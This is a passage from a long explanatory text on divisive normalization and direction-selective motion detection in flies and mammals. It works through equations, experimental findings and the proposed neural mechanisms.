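They then simulated 176 detectors, one for each stimulus. Each detector took a weighted sum of the activity in all 24 glomeruli and responded if the sum passed a threshold. They modelled the detectors loosely on neurons at the next stage in the fly's brain, many of which respond to one particular odour. With raw receptor signals, the detectors gave many false alarms to strong odours, which activate nearly all the glomeruli. Boosting the weak signals made weak odours easier to detect but left most of the false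 alarms. Input gain control largely removed them. Response gain control did worse, because a strong odour pushed every glomerulus down to a similar low level, leaving little difference between them for the detectors to use.

Input gain control also performed best when the detectors had to recognise 19 odours at three concentrations spanning a ten-thousand-fold range. Real flies can distinguish concentrations of the same odour, so normalization cannot remove all information about intensity. In the simulation it removed only some of that information, so strong stimuli still produced larger responses overall.

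These advantages come from a model that applied VM7's sensitivity to all 24 glomeruli, gave each detector input from every glomerulus, and left out the turbulence and background smells that flies encounter. When Olsen and colleagues gave the glomeruli a range of sensitivities, the effects were weaker but in the same direction. Neither simulation shows that a fly without normalization would be worse at finding food.

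The equation also uses average firing over half a second, but projection neurons fire most at the start of an odour. Adding the public odour made their responses briefer, mainly when the private odour was weak. *Slow presynaptic mechanisms that mediate adaptation in the olfactory pathway of Drosophila* describes a separate, slower change in the connections from receptor neurons to projection neurons, which adapts each channel to the average and variability of its recent input. Interfering with inhibition leaves this slow change intact, but an experimenter who measured only the fly's falling responses could confuse it with normalization.

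### The visual cortex of cats and monkeys

The equation began as a correction to a model of vision. In the older model, a simple cell in the primary visual cortex takes a weighted sum of the light in its patch of the scene and fires if the sum passes a threshold. The pattern of weights explains why each cell responds most to bars of a certain orientation and width. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, kept the weighted sum but added inhibition between cells, so each cell's response depended on the contrast of the whole image. With this addition, the model explained much more of what physiologists had recorded.

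One of the problems was contrast saturation. In a purely linear cell, doubling the contrast of a grating should double the response. In real cells the response levels off, and doubling the contrast from 50% to 100% may add very little. *Linearity and Gain Control in V1 Simple Cells* (Carandini, Heeger and Movshon, 1999) shows that this happens even when a cell is firing well below its maximum rate, so a limit on firing rate can't be the explanation. It describes a cell tested with bars of three different widths. Two of the widths suited the cell poorly and drew far fewer impulses, yet the responses to them levelled off as well. The same holds for orientation, where a cell's preference curve becomes taller or shorter as the contrast changes but keeps its shape.

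In the normalization model, the orientation of the grating affects the numerator, while the denominator depends on contrast and hardly at all on orientation. Suppose a neuron's maximum firing rate is 50 impulses per second for vertical bars and 10 for oblique ones. With the constants used earlier, it fires at 40 and 8 when the contrast is 20%, and at 49.5 and 9.9 when the contrast is 100%. Both responses level off at the same contrast, and the vertical response is always five times the oblique one, so the cell can signal orientation at any contrast.

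In the model of the visual cortex, the pool causes both the levelling off and the shift. In the fly, a projection neuron levels off even when a private odour activates only its own channel, so its saturation arises within that channel, and activity elsewhere only shifts the curve. Although the two equations look alike, the same term represents one process in the cortex and two in the fly.

The linear model also could not explain cross-orientation suppression, in which a cell's response to its preferred grating falls when experimenters add a mask at right angles to it, even though the mask alone has no effect. A weighted sum cannot do this, because a stimulus that contributes nothing would leave the sum unchanged. In the presence of a mask with 50% contrast, a cell that Carandini and colleagues describe responded only when the test contrast was high. The mask shifted the cell's contrast curve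 to the right, as in the worked example and as the public odour did in the fly.

The shift is this simple only if the cell ignores the mask completely. Suppose that a second grating drives the cell a little, with a weight of 0.2, while the preferred grating has a weight of 1. With an exponent of 1,

*R* = (*c*₁ + 0.2*c*₂) / (σ + *c*₁ + *c*₂),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two contrasts. If σ is 10% and both contrasts are 40%, the preferred grating alone gives 40/50 = 0.80 and the other alone gives 8/50 = 0.16. Together they give 48/90 = 0.53. The second grating excites the cell when it appears alone and suppresses it when it joins a better stimulus. Physiologists have recorded this switch in real neurons.

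The same calculation shows why normalization leads to averaging. A linear cell would respond to both gratings together with 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96. The model's response is 0.53, much closer to 0.48, the average of the responses to each grating alone. If σ is small compared with the contrasts, the response to two equally strong gratings is almost exactly the average.

When one grating is stronger, the average gives it more weight. For contrasts of 80% and 10%, the formula multiplies the response to the first grating alone by 0.9 and the response to the second alone by 0.2, then adds them. Busse, Wade and Carandini (2009), in *Representation of Concurrent Stimuli by Population Activity in Visual Cortex*, found this kind of pattern using electrode arrays in the cat's primary visual cortex. The population's response to two superimposed gratings was a weighted sum of its responses to each one, and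 the weights depended strongly on their relative contrast. When the difference in contrast is large enough, the population responds almost as if the weaker grating were absent.

Similar averaging occurs at later stages of the monkey's visual system. Louie and Glimcher cite recordings from an area that handles motion, where two moving patterns together produce much less firing than the sum of their separate responses, and from an area that handles objects, where the response to a pair of objects is close to the average of the separate responses. These later areas may not do any dividing themselves, because normalization already takes place in the retina and again in the primary visual cortex, and their neurons could inherit the effect from the cells that send them input.

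Carandini and colleagues tested the model on simple cells in anaesthetized macaques, using very large sets of gratings and pairs of gratings, and the equations fitted the responses well. Their version attributed the division to a particular change in the cell membrane, but they acknowledged that they had recorded only impulses and had no direct evidence of that change. The basic equation also leaves out timing. Responses in the cat's visual cortex arrive earlier as contrast rises, by about 47 milliseconds on average in one set of measurements, and only a fuller version of the model captures this.

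The evidence is also less direct than in the fly. Any image that drives a cortical neuron also drives many others in its pool, so the neuron has no private stimulus. Experimenters can choose a mask that does not drive the neuron, but they have to infer the pool's activity from the image. Olsen and colleagues, in contrast, measured the total activity of the receptors.

### What belongs in the pool

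In the simplest model, cells of all orientations contribute equally to the pool, but later studies have found this too simple. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* used a more flexible model to learn which filters divided which from neurons' responses to natural images, and found that suppression depended on orientation.

Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023), in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3*, reached a similar conclusion from brain scans of people. They compared responses to straight, parallel contours with responses to curved ones, and found that the model with the untuned pool could not explain the difference. A scan measures the combined activity of many neurons, so it is weaker evidence about what any one of them computes. Electrical recordings at that scale can also mislead. *Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural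 Measures* notes that the suppression often looks quite different in signals summed over a population, such as those recorded from the scalp, than in the firing of single neurons.

These studies revise the normalization pool but still divide by it. The changes make the model more accurate, but they also let it fit a wider range of possible results.

### Awake mice

Much of the classic work used anaesthetized cats and monkeys. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, looked for the same effects in awake mice. They showed the mice two gratings at right angles, separately and then together, and recorded the responses with calcium imaging and electrodes. The imaging produced usable data from 341 neurons, and the electrodes from 63 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster.

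They measured the strength of normalization with an index. If *S* is the sum of the responses to the separate gratings and *P* is the response to both together, the index is (*S* − *P*) / (*S* + *P*). A cell that adds the two responses has an index of 0. A cell that averages them has *P* equal to half of *S*, which gives an index of 0.33.

The median index was 0.15 with imaging and 0.13 with electrodes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An index of 0.15 means that the response to both gratings together was about 74% of the sum of the responses to each alone. Averaging would make it 50%, so the typical mouse neuron was about halfway between adding and averaging.

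The neurons also varied widely. In the imaging data, the middle half had indices from 0.03 to 0.25, so their responses ranged from about 94% of the sum down to 60%. About a quarter of the units that Zayyad and colleagues recorded with electrodes responded to the pair at least as strongly as addition predicts. Monkey neurons vary too, but normalization seems somewhat stronger in them, with a median index of about 0.2 in the motion area. That comparison is rough, because the experiments used different stimuli and brain areas.

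The index shows that responses fall short of the sum, but not why. Subtraction would also raise it, as would a neuron nearing its maximum firing rate. To identify division in the mouse, researchers would need to compare whole families of contrast curves, as Olsen and colleagues did for the fly. The results fit a common operation with adjustable strength, but the population average hides the fact that many mouse neurons show little of it.

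### Other senses, decisions and other animals

Louie and Glimcher survey reports of normalization in many other systems. In the zebrafish's olfactory bulb, the vertebrate counterpart of the fly's antennal lobe, a dense network of local neurons evens out responses to odours of very different strengths. In rats, activity measured in the bulb better predicts which odours the animals treat as similar after researchers normalize the measurements. This shows that a normalized signal would be useful to the rat, but the researchers calculated that signal and did not record it in the brain. Neurons in the auditory cortex adjust their gain to the contrast of recent sounds, and brain scans suggest that in people, touching one finger suppresses the response to touch on another finger of the same hand.

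The case for normalization in combining the senses rests on a successful prediction. Some neurons in the monkey's cortex use both vision and the balance organs of the inner ear to signal which way the animal is moving. A model published in 2011 implied that a weak input from one sense should excite such a neuron on its own but suppress it when combined with a stronger input from the other sense, as the second grating did in the example above. Recordings published in 2017 confirmed this effect, which would be surprising if the neurons just added their inputs.

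Normalization may also affect how the brain represents value. Certain neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex fire more when the monkey will get more juice for looking at a particular target. They fire less when the other targets become more valuable, even though the reward for their own target has not changed. The normalization equation fits these responses better than models in which the neurons signal absolute value. The inputs to the equation are amounts of juice set by the experimenter, so the responses match the equation's form, but little is known about the signals that enter it. Researchers have also extended the model to attention by assuming that attention strengthens a neuron's input before the division.

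Nematode worms could add a third phylum. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* used a model of normalization in the worm's chemical senses to explain why a third option sometimes changes the worm's preference between two others and sometimes does not. The evidence is the worms' choices, which other mechanisms could also produce. Nobody has fitted the equation to neurons in an octopus's optic lobe either, so the strong evidence for divisive normalization still comes from two phyla, arthropods and chordates.

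## How different nervous tissue carries out division

Neurons have no part dedicated to division, but physiologists have proposed at least half a dozen ways that membranes, synapses and networks could produce responses that fit the normalization equation. Experiments have largely identified the mechanism in the fly's antennal lobe, while several candidates remain in the mammalian cortex, where more than one may operate.

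### Presynaptic inhibition in the fly

When an impulse reaches the end of a fly's receptor neuron, calcium enters and the ending releases transmitter onto a projection neuron. Local neurons, many of which reach most of the glomeruli, release the inhibitory transmitter GABA onto these endings. GABA probably reduces the calcium that enters with each impulse, so the ending releases less transmitter. Physiologists call this presynaptic inhibition because it acts on the sending side of the synapse.

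To see why the result is division, suppose that inhibition cuts the release to a fraction *k* of its normal value. The projection neuron then behaves as if the receptor rate were *kr* instead of *r*, and the fly's equation becomes

*P* = *P*ₘₐₓ(*kr*)¹·⁵ / [(*kr*)¹·⁵ + σ¹·⁵] = *P*ₘₐₓ*r*¹·⁵ / [*r*¹·⁵ + (σ/*k*)¹·⁵]

Inhibition acts as input gain control, raising σ to σ/*k* without changing the maximum response. Raising the half-maximal receptor rate from 12 to 60 impulses per second, as in the earlier VM7 example, would require a *k* of 0.2. As Olsen and colleagues point out, the order matters, because inhibition that acted after the response had levelled off would lower the maximum response instead.

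The levelling off has two main causes. One is the projection neuron's refractory period, a brief time after each impulse when it is harder to fire. The other is synaptic depression, in which a synapse weakens with use. In a simple model of depression, each impulse releases a fraction *U* of the transmitter still available, *x*, and the store refills with a time constant τ. At a steady rate *r*, refilling, (1 − *x*)/τ, balances release, *Uxr*, which gives

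release = *Ur* / (1 + *U*τ*r*)

If *U* is 0.5 and τ is 0.2 seconds, release reaches half its maximum at 10 impulses per second and 91% of its maximum at 100 impulses per second. The synapse in effect divides by its own activity, without help from other neurons.

The drugs that eliminated the public odour's effect block GABA, which fits this account. When Olsen and Wilson removed most of the input from other glomeruli in *Lateral presynaptic inhibition mediates gain control in an olfactory circuit*, the projection neurons responded to a wider range of odours. But the site of inhibition varies. *Odor mixtures of opposing valence unveil inter-glomerular crosstalk* describes four glomeruli that respond to attractive odours. In two, GABA acts only on the endings of the incoming axons, while in the other two it also acts on the projection neurons.

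### Shunting inhibition

Shunting inhibition opens channels in the receiving neuron's membrane that let current leak out but do not themselves move the voltage away from rest. Carandini and colleagues attributed normalization in the visual cortex to this kind of membrane change.

Let *V* be the voltage above rest, *C* the membrane's capacity to store charge, *I* the input current, *g*ₗ the cell's ordinary leak and *g*ₛ the extra leak from shunting. The membrane equation is

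*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − (*g*ₗ + *g*ₛ)*V*

When the voltage is steady the left side is zero, so

*V* = *I* / (*g*ₗ + *g*ₛ)

If the shunt conductance *g*ₛ grows in proportion to the pooled activity of other neurons, the voltage follows the normalization equation with an exponent of 1, and the leak conductance *g*ₗ corresponds to σ. A shunt equal to the leak halves the voltage at every input strength.

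This holds only while the cell is silent. A firing cell never reaches the steady voltage, because each time *V* climbs to a threshold θ the cell fires and resets. With strong input the climb from 0 to θ is nearly straight, so the average voltage is about θ/2 and the leak removes an average current of (*g*ₗ + *g*ₛ)θ/2. Each impulse needs a charge of *C*θ, so the firing rate is

*f* ≈ [*I* − (*g*ₗ + *g*ₛ)θ/2] / (*C*θ)

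Now *g*ₛ appears in a subtracted term. If θ is 20 millivolts, *C* is 500 picofarads and *g*ₗ is 10 nanosiemens, currents of 1,100 and 2,100 picoamps give 100 and 200 impulses per second. A shunt of 10 nanosiemens, which would halve the voltage of a silent cell, lowers these rates to about 90 and 190.

*Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model* (Song, Ruff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that also found that shunting alone subtracts from firing rates. Similarly, in a simulated spinal neuron from *Reduction of anion reversal potential subverts the inhibitory control of firing rate*, shunting bent the voltage curve downwards, as division should, when impulses were disabled, but had little effect on the firing rate when the neuron could spike. Other membrane currents also affect whether inhibition divides or subtracts. In a model described in *Gain control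 with A-type potassium current*, doubling one potassium conductance made the same inhibition subtractive instead of divisive.

There is direct evidence that inhibition contributes to division below the firing threshold. In *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus*, experimenters recorded the voltage responses of single cells to combinations of inputs. The combined responses were smaller than the sum and fitted a normalization equation. When the experimenters blocked GABA with a drug, the responses moved much closer to simple addition. The comparison involved only eight cells, and it measured not firing rate but voltage, which is where the derivation predicts division.

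### Depression, noise and saturating inputs in the cortex

The New York University lecture slides *V1 Computational Theory* list several alternatives to shunting, including synaptic depression where axons from the thalamus, the relay between retina and cortex, contact cortical cells. A single relay cell has little preference for orientation, so a horizontal mask excites many of the same axons as a vertical test grating. The extra impulses use up transmitter, so the test has less effect on the cortical cell. In this account, the denominator is the recent activity of the cortical cell's own inputs.

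Another candidate is background synaptic activity, in which excitation and inhibition rise together. The added conductance shifts the cell's firing curve to the right, as in the derivation above. But random fluctuations sometimes push the voltage over the threshold even when the average input is too weak to do so, which raises the firing rate for weak inputs. Together the two effects can make the curve less steep, which amounts to division. Song and colleagues credit work from 2002 with showing that balanced changes of this kind can divide firing rates, but that finding does not show that a mask produces such a change in the visual cortex.

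Normalization might also arise without a dedicated mechanism, from two ordinary limits on neurons. Relay cells saturate at high contrast, and no cell's firing rate can fall below zero. Suppose a cortical cell adds the inputs from a row of relay cells, and a bright bar of the test grating gives each relay cell a contrast of 40%. A mask at right angles, also with a contrast of 40%, raises the contrast to 80% for half the row and cancels it for the other half. If the relay cells were linear, the total would stay the same. If their response is *c* / (*c* + 40), where *c* is the contrast in percent, it is 0.50 at 40%, 0.67 at 80% and 0 at zero. The average therefore drops by a third, from 0.50 to 0.33. The cortical cell's threshold, which works roughly like squaring, increases the drop to more than half.

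The evidence for this account is fairly good. Heeger and Zemlianova (2020), in *Dynamic Normalization*, accept that saturation and the floor at zero in relay cells can largely explain the suppression measured in the cat's primary visual cortex. They also cite an experiment in which masks that changed too fast to drive cortical cells still suppressed them, so other cortical cells are very unlikely to have carried the suppression. The result fits saturating inputs, but also synaptic depression and fast inhibition driven directly by the thalamus. Few experimenters have tested these explanations in macaques, and Heeger and Zemlianova see a consensus that cortical circuits contribute to the suppression.

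### Withdrawal of excitation

Sato, Haider and colleagues (2016) examined long-range connections in the visual cortex, which recruit both excitatory and inhibitory synapses and cause divisive normalization. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the results, adding a non-preferred stimulus reduced both excitation and inhibition, so the response shrank because the cell lost excitation. This is hard to reconcile with the traditional explanation that a second stimulus increases inhibition, and with shunting or background noise, which both need inhibition to rise.

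A loss of excitation can divide a response if cortical cells excite one another. Suppose a group of similar cells receives an outside input *I* and feeds back a fraction *w* of its response *R* to itself. Then *R* = *I* + *wR*, so *R* = *I* / (1 − *w*). The group amplifies its input fivefold when *w* = 0.8, but only twofold when *w* = 0.5. A second stimulus that reduced *w* from 0.8 to 0.5 would divide the response by 2.5, whatever the strength of the input.

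However, the lost excitation need not have come from neighbouring cortical cells. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* discusses the same dispute over a related effect, in which stimuli outside a cell's patch of the scene suppress the cell's response. Explanations based on lost excitation usually trace the loss to the thalamus, though feedback from higher cortical areas is another possible source.

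### Division through network dynamics

Recurrent models, in which neurons feed back onto one another, show how a circuit might adjust its own amplification. Heeger and Zemlianova built one from principal cells, whose firing is the output, and two types of modulator cell that control how strongly the principal cells excite themselves. The modulators are nearly silent when input is weak, so the circuit amplifies it strongly, but strong input activates them and they shut the amplification down.

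If each principal cell feeds back only onto itself, a little algebra shows where the circuit settles under constant input. Let *D* be a cell's driving input, *v* its voltage, *R* = *v*² its firing rate and *B* a constant input gain. Then

*v* = *BD* + *v* / (1 + *a*)

where *a* is the activity of the first modulator. The second modulator, *u*, controls the first so that *a* / (1 + *a*) = √*u*. Substituting this gives *v*√*u* = *BD*, and squaring gives *Ru* = *B*²*D*². The second modulator also sums over the pool:

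*u*ⱼ = *B*²σ² + Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*R*ₖ*u*ₖ = *B*²(σ² + Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*D*ₖ²)

Dividing the previous result by *u* leaves

*R*ⱼ = *D*ⱼ² / (σ² + Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ*D*ₖ²)

which is the normalization equation with weights on the pool.

The exact match is no evidence that a brain works this way, because Heeger and Zemlianova designed their equations to produce it. Response timing is a better test. In their simulations, the circuit amplified weak stimuli about a hundredfold and took up to 60 milliseconds to integrate them, compared with about 6 for strong ones. This agrees with the faster responses that physiologists record at high contrast, and the model also generates the rhythmic activity common in the visual cortex. But the model needs cells with extremely short time constants of 1 or 2 milliseconds. With time constants of 10 milliseconds, the circuit would take an unrealistic 600 milliseconds to integrate a weak stimulus.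 In the related model in *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication*, the equation holds only approximately when the wiring is more realistic, with cells exciting and inhibiting their neighbours in a centre-surround pattern.

A network whose cells only subtract can also produce division. If inhibition *S* reduces a neuron's input *e*, and its response settles at *x* = *e* − *S*, this is equivalent to *x* = *e* / (1 + *S*/*x*). In *Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Dynamics*, Malo, Esteve-Taboada and Bertalmío (2019) worked out the correspondence for a standard network model of this kind and showed that the normalized state is stable. In the divisive form, however, the weights in the normalization pool change with the stimulus, although the network's wiring stays fixed.

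### Why some neurons normalize more than others

Song and colleagues used a network of spiking neurons to study why normalization is strong in some cortical cells and almost absent in others. A layer representing the primary visual cortex sent input to 20,000 excitatory and 5,000 inhibitory neurons representing a later visual area. The researchers presented two striped patches in different places, with their stripes at right angles to each other, first separately and then together. They measured normalization by dividing the sum of a neuron's responses to the separate patches by its response to the pair, so 1 means the neuron added the two responses and 2 means it averaged them. Most model neurons fell between 1 and 2, with a spread similar to that of neurons recorded in two visual areas of macaques.

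The typical index came from adding the inputs and did not require any circuit to perform division. Input neurons fired at an average of 10 impulses per second when their patch was present and 5 when it was absent. Each patch alone therefore gave a total input of 10 + 5 = 15, and both together gave 20. The index for the input was (15 + 15)/20 = 1.5, which was also the most common value among the neurons' own indices.

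The differences between neurons came mainly from inhibition within the network. Song and colleagues calculated the same index for each type of current and compared it with the index for firing rate across 8,663 neurons. The correlation was −0.70 for inhibition, but only 0.19 for input from the first layer and 0.22 for excitation within the network. The correlation for inhibition was negative because strongly normalized neurons received relatively more inhibition when both patches were present. Weakening the connections within the network narrowed the range of indices, as did giving every neuron the same number of incoming connections of each type.

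The model also reproduced a pattern that Song and colleagues had not built into it. In the macaque recordings, pairs of neurons with similar indices tended to vary together from trial to trial more than pairs with different indices, even when their orientation preferences were equally similar. A rival recurrent model, in which inhibition is also subtractive, did not show this pattern once the researchers had matched the neurons' preferences.

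These results make inhibition a plausible source of the variation, but the macaque recordings contain only impulses, so nobody has checked the predicted currents in those neurons. The model also treats all inhibitory cells as one type. *Mechanistic basis of dynamic and heterogeneous divisive normalization in visual cortex*, an imaging study in mice, linked the strength of suppression to differences in the balance of excitation and inhibition, and also to reduced input from below the cortex. Such input contributes little to the variation between Song and colleagues' model neurons.

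### How well the difference in mechanism is established

There is good experimental evidence that flies and mammals normalize by different means, at least in the antennal lobe and the primary visual cortex. In the fly, suppression depends on GABA released by neurons that connect the channels. In the cortex, much of the suppression seems to begin in the inputs, and inhibition can fall during suppression. But this evidence mostly shows that the cortex does not use the fly's method. Which method it does use is still open, and the recurrent models show only that certain circuits could produce normalization. GABA and synaptic depression also appear in the accounts of both animals, so the difference may lie more in where these processes act than in which processes are involved.

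| Mechanism | Animal | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Presynaptic inhibition by GABA | Fruit fly | Strong: blocking GABA abolishes the suppression |
| Synaptic depression within one channel | Fruit fly | Good for the levelling off, which also involves the refractory period |
| GABA inhibition below the firing threshold | Mammal (hippocampus) | Direct, but from eight cells |
| Shunting inhibition alone | Mammal (cortex) | Weak for firing rates, where theory predicts subtraction |
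| Synaptic depression of thalamic inputs | Mammal (cortex) | Indirect: fits suppression by very fast masks |
| Balanced background activity | Mammal (cortex) | Shown to be possible, not shown to cause normalization |
| Saturating inputs and a spike threshold | Cat, mouse | Fairly strong in the primary visual cortex, untested in later areas |
| Withdrawal of excitation | Mammal (visual cortex) | Direct, but the source of the lost excitation is disputed |
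| Recurrent network dynamics | Models of mammalian cortex | Models that match some recordings |

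## Detecting the direction of motion in flies and mammals

A photoreceptor's signal changes with the brightness of one point in the scene. A bright spot crossing that point produces the same signal whether it moves left or right, so a single photoreceptor cannot signal direction. The smallest circuit that can signal direction, called an elementary motion detector, compares the light at two neighbouring points over time.

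Adding the two signals would not be enough to detect direction, because the sum over time is the same for both directions (Borst and Groschner, 2023, *How Flies See Motion*). The circuit needs a nonlinear step whose result depends on whether the two signals coincide.

### Delay, multiply and subtract

Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt worked out the best-known detector in 1956 by watching a tethered beetle turn on a spherical treadmill. Let *A* be the signal from a point on the left, *B* the signal from its neighbour on the right, and *A*′ and *B*′ delayed copies of each. One half of the detector multiplies *A*′ by *B*, the mirror-image half multiplies *B*′ by *A*, and the output is the difference:

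*A*′*B* − *B*′*A*

Suppose a spot takes 50 milliseconds to travel between the two points, the delay is also 50 milliseconds, and each point produces a brief pulse of height 1. If the spot moves right, *A* pulses at 0 milliseconds and *B* at 50. The delayed pulse *A*′ also arrives at 50, so *A*′*B* = 1. *B*′ arrives at 100, when *A* is zero, so *B*′*A* = 0 and the output is +1.

If the spot moves left, *B* pulses at 0 and *A* at 50. *B*′ coincides with *A*, but *A*′ arrives too late to overlap with *B*, so the output is −1.

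With pulses this brief, a spot that took 20 or 200 milliseconds would produce no output. Real delays smear the pulse out, so the response falls off gradually on either side of a best speed. A slow movement and a fast one can therefore produce the same output, which makes the detector a poor measure of speed. The output also depends on contrast, since doubling both pulses quadruples their product. Borst and Groschner report that flies' turning, and recordings from large neurons in their brains, closely match many of the model's less obvious predictions.

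Research on human vision often uses the motion energy model instead. It combines the same signals into filters for each direction, squares the results, and subtracts leftward energy from rightward. In a two-point version,

rightward energy = (*A*′ + *B*)² + (*A* − *B*′)²

leftward energy = (*A*′ − *B*)² + (*A* + *B*′)²

When we expand the squares and subtract, the terms *A*², *B*², *A*′² and *B*′² cancel and leave 4(*A*′*B* − *B*′*A*), four times the output of the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector. Nobody could distinguish the two models by their final outputs, but their intermediate steps differ. For example, a single flash at *A* produces both rightward and leftward energy, which cancel, but produces nothing in either half of the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector. Only recordings from inside the circuit could show which algorithm an animal uses.

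### The veto and the three-arm detector

Horace Barlow and William Levick studied direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina and proposed in 1965 that a delayed signal might block another signal instead of amplifying it. Division is one way to approximate such a veto. For a cell that prefers rightward motion, we could write

*R* = *A* / (1 + 9*B*′)

With the same two pulses, rightward motion gives a response of 1 because *B*′ arrives long after *A*. Leftward motion makes *B*′ coincide with *A*, which cuts the response to 0.1. The Hassenstein-Reichardt detector enhances the response to the preferred direction, while the Barlow-Levick detector suppresses the response to the opposite, or null, direction.

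A three-arm detector does both. It takes signals from three points in a row, multiplies the middle one by a delayed signal from one side, and divides it by a delayed signal from the other. To let the middle point also respond on its own, we can write

*R* = *B*(1 + *A*′) / (1 + 4*C*′)

A flash at *B* alone produces a response of 1, rightward (preferred) motion produces 2, and leftward (null) motion produces 0.2. Enhancement alone would make the preferred response twice the null response, suppression alone would make it five times the null response, and together they make it ten times the null response.

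Haag, Mishra and Borst (2017), in *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, tested for both enhancement and suppression in the fruit fly. They used a telescope to aim spots of light at single points of the fly's visual mosaic, first one point and then its neighbour, and measured calcium in the T4 and T5 cells, the first neurons in the visual system that respond selectively to direction. They then subtracted the sum of the responses to the two spots alone from the response to each sequence. A positive remainder for the preferred direction means enhancement, and a negative remainder for the null direction means suppression.

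Both types of cell showed enhancement and suppression, on opposite sides of the patch of the scene that drives the cell. In T5 cells, spots 8 degrees wide revealed both effects, but spots 5 degrees wide revealed suppression with little or no enhancement. An experimenter who used only the smaller spots might have concluded that T5 cells were Barlow-Levick detectors.

### The fly's circuit

A fruit fly's eye has about 750 facets, and neighbouring facets point about 5 degrees apart. The brain behind the eye is arranged in matching columns, one for each point of the scene, and each column has about 100 types of neuron.

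The photoreceptors pass their signals to a first layer of neurons. In this layer, cells called L1 supply an ON pathway, which carries increases in brightness, and L2, L3 and L4 supply an OFF pathway, which carries decreases. Blocking the output of L1 weakens the responses of later neurons to moving bright edges, and blocking L2 weakens their responses to moving dark edges. The next neurons along each pathway filter the signals, some quickly and some slowly, but none of them responds more strongly to one direction of motion than to others.

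Their signals meet on the dendrites, or input branches, of T4 cells in the ON pathway and T5 cells in the OFF pathway. Each T4 dendrite spans about seven columns. T4 and T5 cells each have four subtypes, and calcium imaging shows that one prefers motion to the front, one to the back, one up and one down. Each subtype sends its axons to its own layer of the next region, the lobula plate.

When experimenters blocked both T4 and T5 cells, flies stopped turning to follow a moving scene. When experimenters also clipped one wing, these flies circled, while flies with working T4 and T5 cells largely compensated for the damage. Experimenters have not yet found a response to the direction of visual motion that persists when both cell types are blocked.

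The subtraction comes next, in large tangential cells in the lobula plate that pool signals from hundreds of columns. T4 and T5 cells with the matching preference excite them directly. Those with the opposite preference excite inhibitory neurons, the lobula plate intrinsic cells, which inhibit the tangential cells. When these inhibitory neurons were silenced, tangential cells still responded to their preferred direction but no longer showed the usual negative response to the null direction. They also responded to expanding patterns, such as those a fly sees when it moves forwards, which normally evoke little response.

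The fly's circuit needs fewer detectors than Hassenstein and Reichardt's diagram. It computes each direction once and reverses the sign of the result, instead of using a separate mirror-image detector for every subtraction.

### How a T4 cell multiplies

A T4 cell has three groups of inputs in a row along its dendrite, as the three-arm detector requires. On the side that motion in the preferred direction reaches first, a neuron called Mi9 releases glutamate, which inhibits the T4 cell. In the middle, Mi1 and Tm3 release acetylcholine, which excites it. On the far side, Mi4, C3 and CT1 release GABA, which also inhibits it.

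The GABA neurons are an obvious source of the veto. Multiplication is harder to explain, because the only input on the preferred side is inhibitory. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) explains it with voltage recordings from T4 cells and five types of input neuron in living flies. Mi9 is active in the dark and becomes inactive when light reaches its point of the scene. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction therefore first removes inhibition from the T4 cell and then excites it through Mi1 and Tm3.

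A simplified form of their membrane equation shows why this acts like multiplication. Measure every conductance in multiples of the cell's ordinary leak. Let *g*ₑ be the excitatory conductance and *g*ᵢ the inhibitory one, and suppose that excitation pulls the voltage towards a level 50 millivolts above rest while inhibition holds it at rest. Then the voltage above rest is

*V* = 50*g*ₑ / (1 + *g*ᵢ + *g*ₑ)

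If Mi9 contributes an inhibitory conductance of 3 in the dark, an excitatory conductance of 1 raises the voltage by 50/5 = 10 millivolts. Removing the inhibition without adding excitation leaves the voltage unchanged. Removing the inhibition and adding the excitation together raises it by 50/2 = 25 millivolts, far more than the sum of the separate effects. Two excitatory inputs could not exceed the sum of their separate effects in the same passive membrane, because without inhibition each would give 25 millivolts alone but the two together would give only 33.

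When the bright edge moves in the null direction, it reaches the GABA neurons first. Their inhibition is slow enough to be present when the excitation arrives, and it cancels most of the response.

Groschner and colleagues fed the recorded input signals into a model of this kind, with one adjustable weight and one threshold for each type of input. The model reproduced the T4 cells' responses to bright and dark edges moving in both directions. They also tested the mechanism more directly by measuring the cell's electrical resistance, which should rise when inhibition lifts. As a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, the resistance rose to about 147% of its starting value just before the voltage peaked. It did not rise for motion in the null direction or for dark edges.

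Genetic interference removed most of GluClα, the chloride channel receptor through which glutamate inhibits T4 cells. The cells' resistance was then permanently high, and their tuning broadened. When an edge moved in a direction 60 degrees from the preferred one, normal T4 cells gave about 73% of their best response, while the altered cells gave about 90%. The receptor sharpens tuning mainly by weakening responses to other directions, and does not strengthen the voltage response to the preferred direction.

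The change also affected behaviour. Flies without the receptor in T4 and T5 turned too far in response to moving bright edges, but turned normally in response to dark ones. T5 cells have this receptor only on their axon terminals, so the fault probably lay in the dendrites of T4, where the multiplication takes place. In another test, flies controlled the position of a dark bar by walking. Normal flies kept the bar in front of them. Flies without the receptor walked at a similar pace but did no better than chance.

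These experiments connect one molecule to one arithmetic step and to the animal's behaviour. The evidence for the link to behaviour is slightly weaker than for the link to tuning, because removing the receptor also raised the T4 cells' resting voltage by about 12 millivolts, which could affect the signals they send even when nothing moves.

T5 cells must amplify in some other way. Their input on the preferred side is excitatory and responds to darkening, as their central inputs do, so a dark edge cannot release them from inhibition. Borst and Groschner list the mechanism as unknown. If enhancement in T4 and T5 counts as one operation, a single fly carries it out in two different ways.

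### Starburst cells in the mammalian retina

In rabbits and mice, direction selectivity appears within the eye, two or three synapses after the photoreceptors. Some of the retina's output neurons, called direction-selective ganglion cells, fire strongly in response to motion in one direction and very little in response to motion in the opposite direction. *Visual Circuits for Direction Selectivity* (Mauss, Vlasits and colleagues, 2017) describes how these cells depend on starburst amacrine cells, whose dendrites spread from the cell body like the spokes of a wheel.

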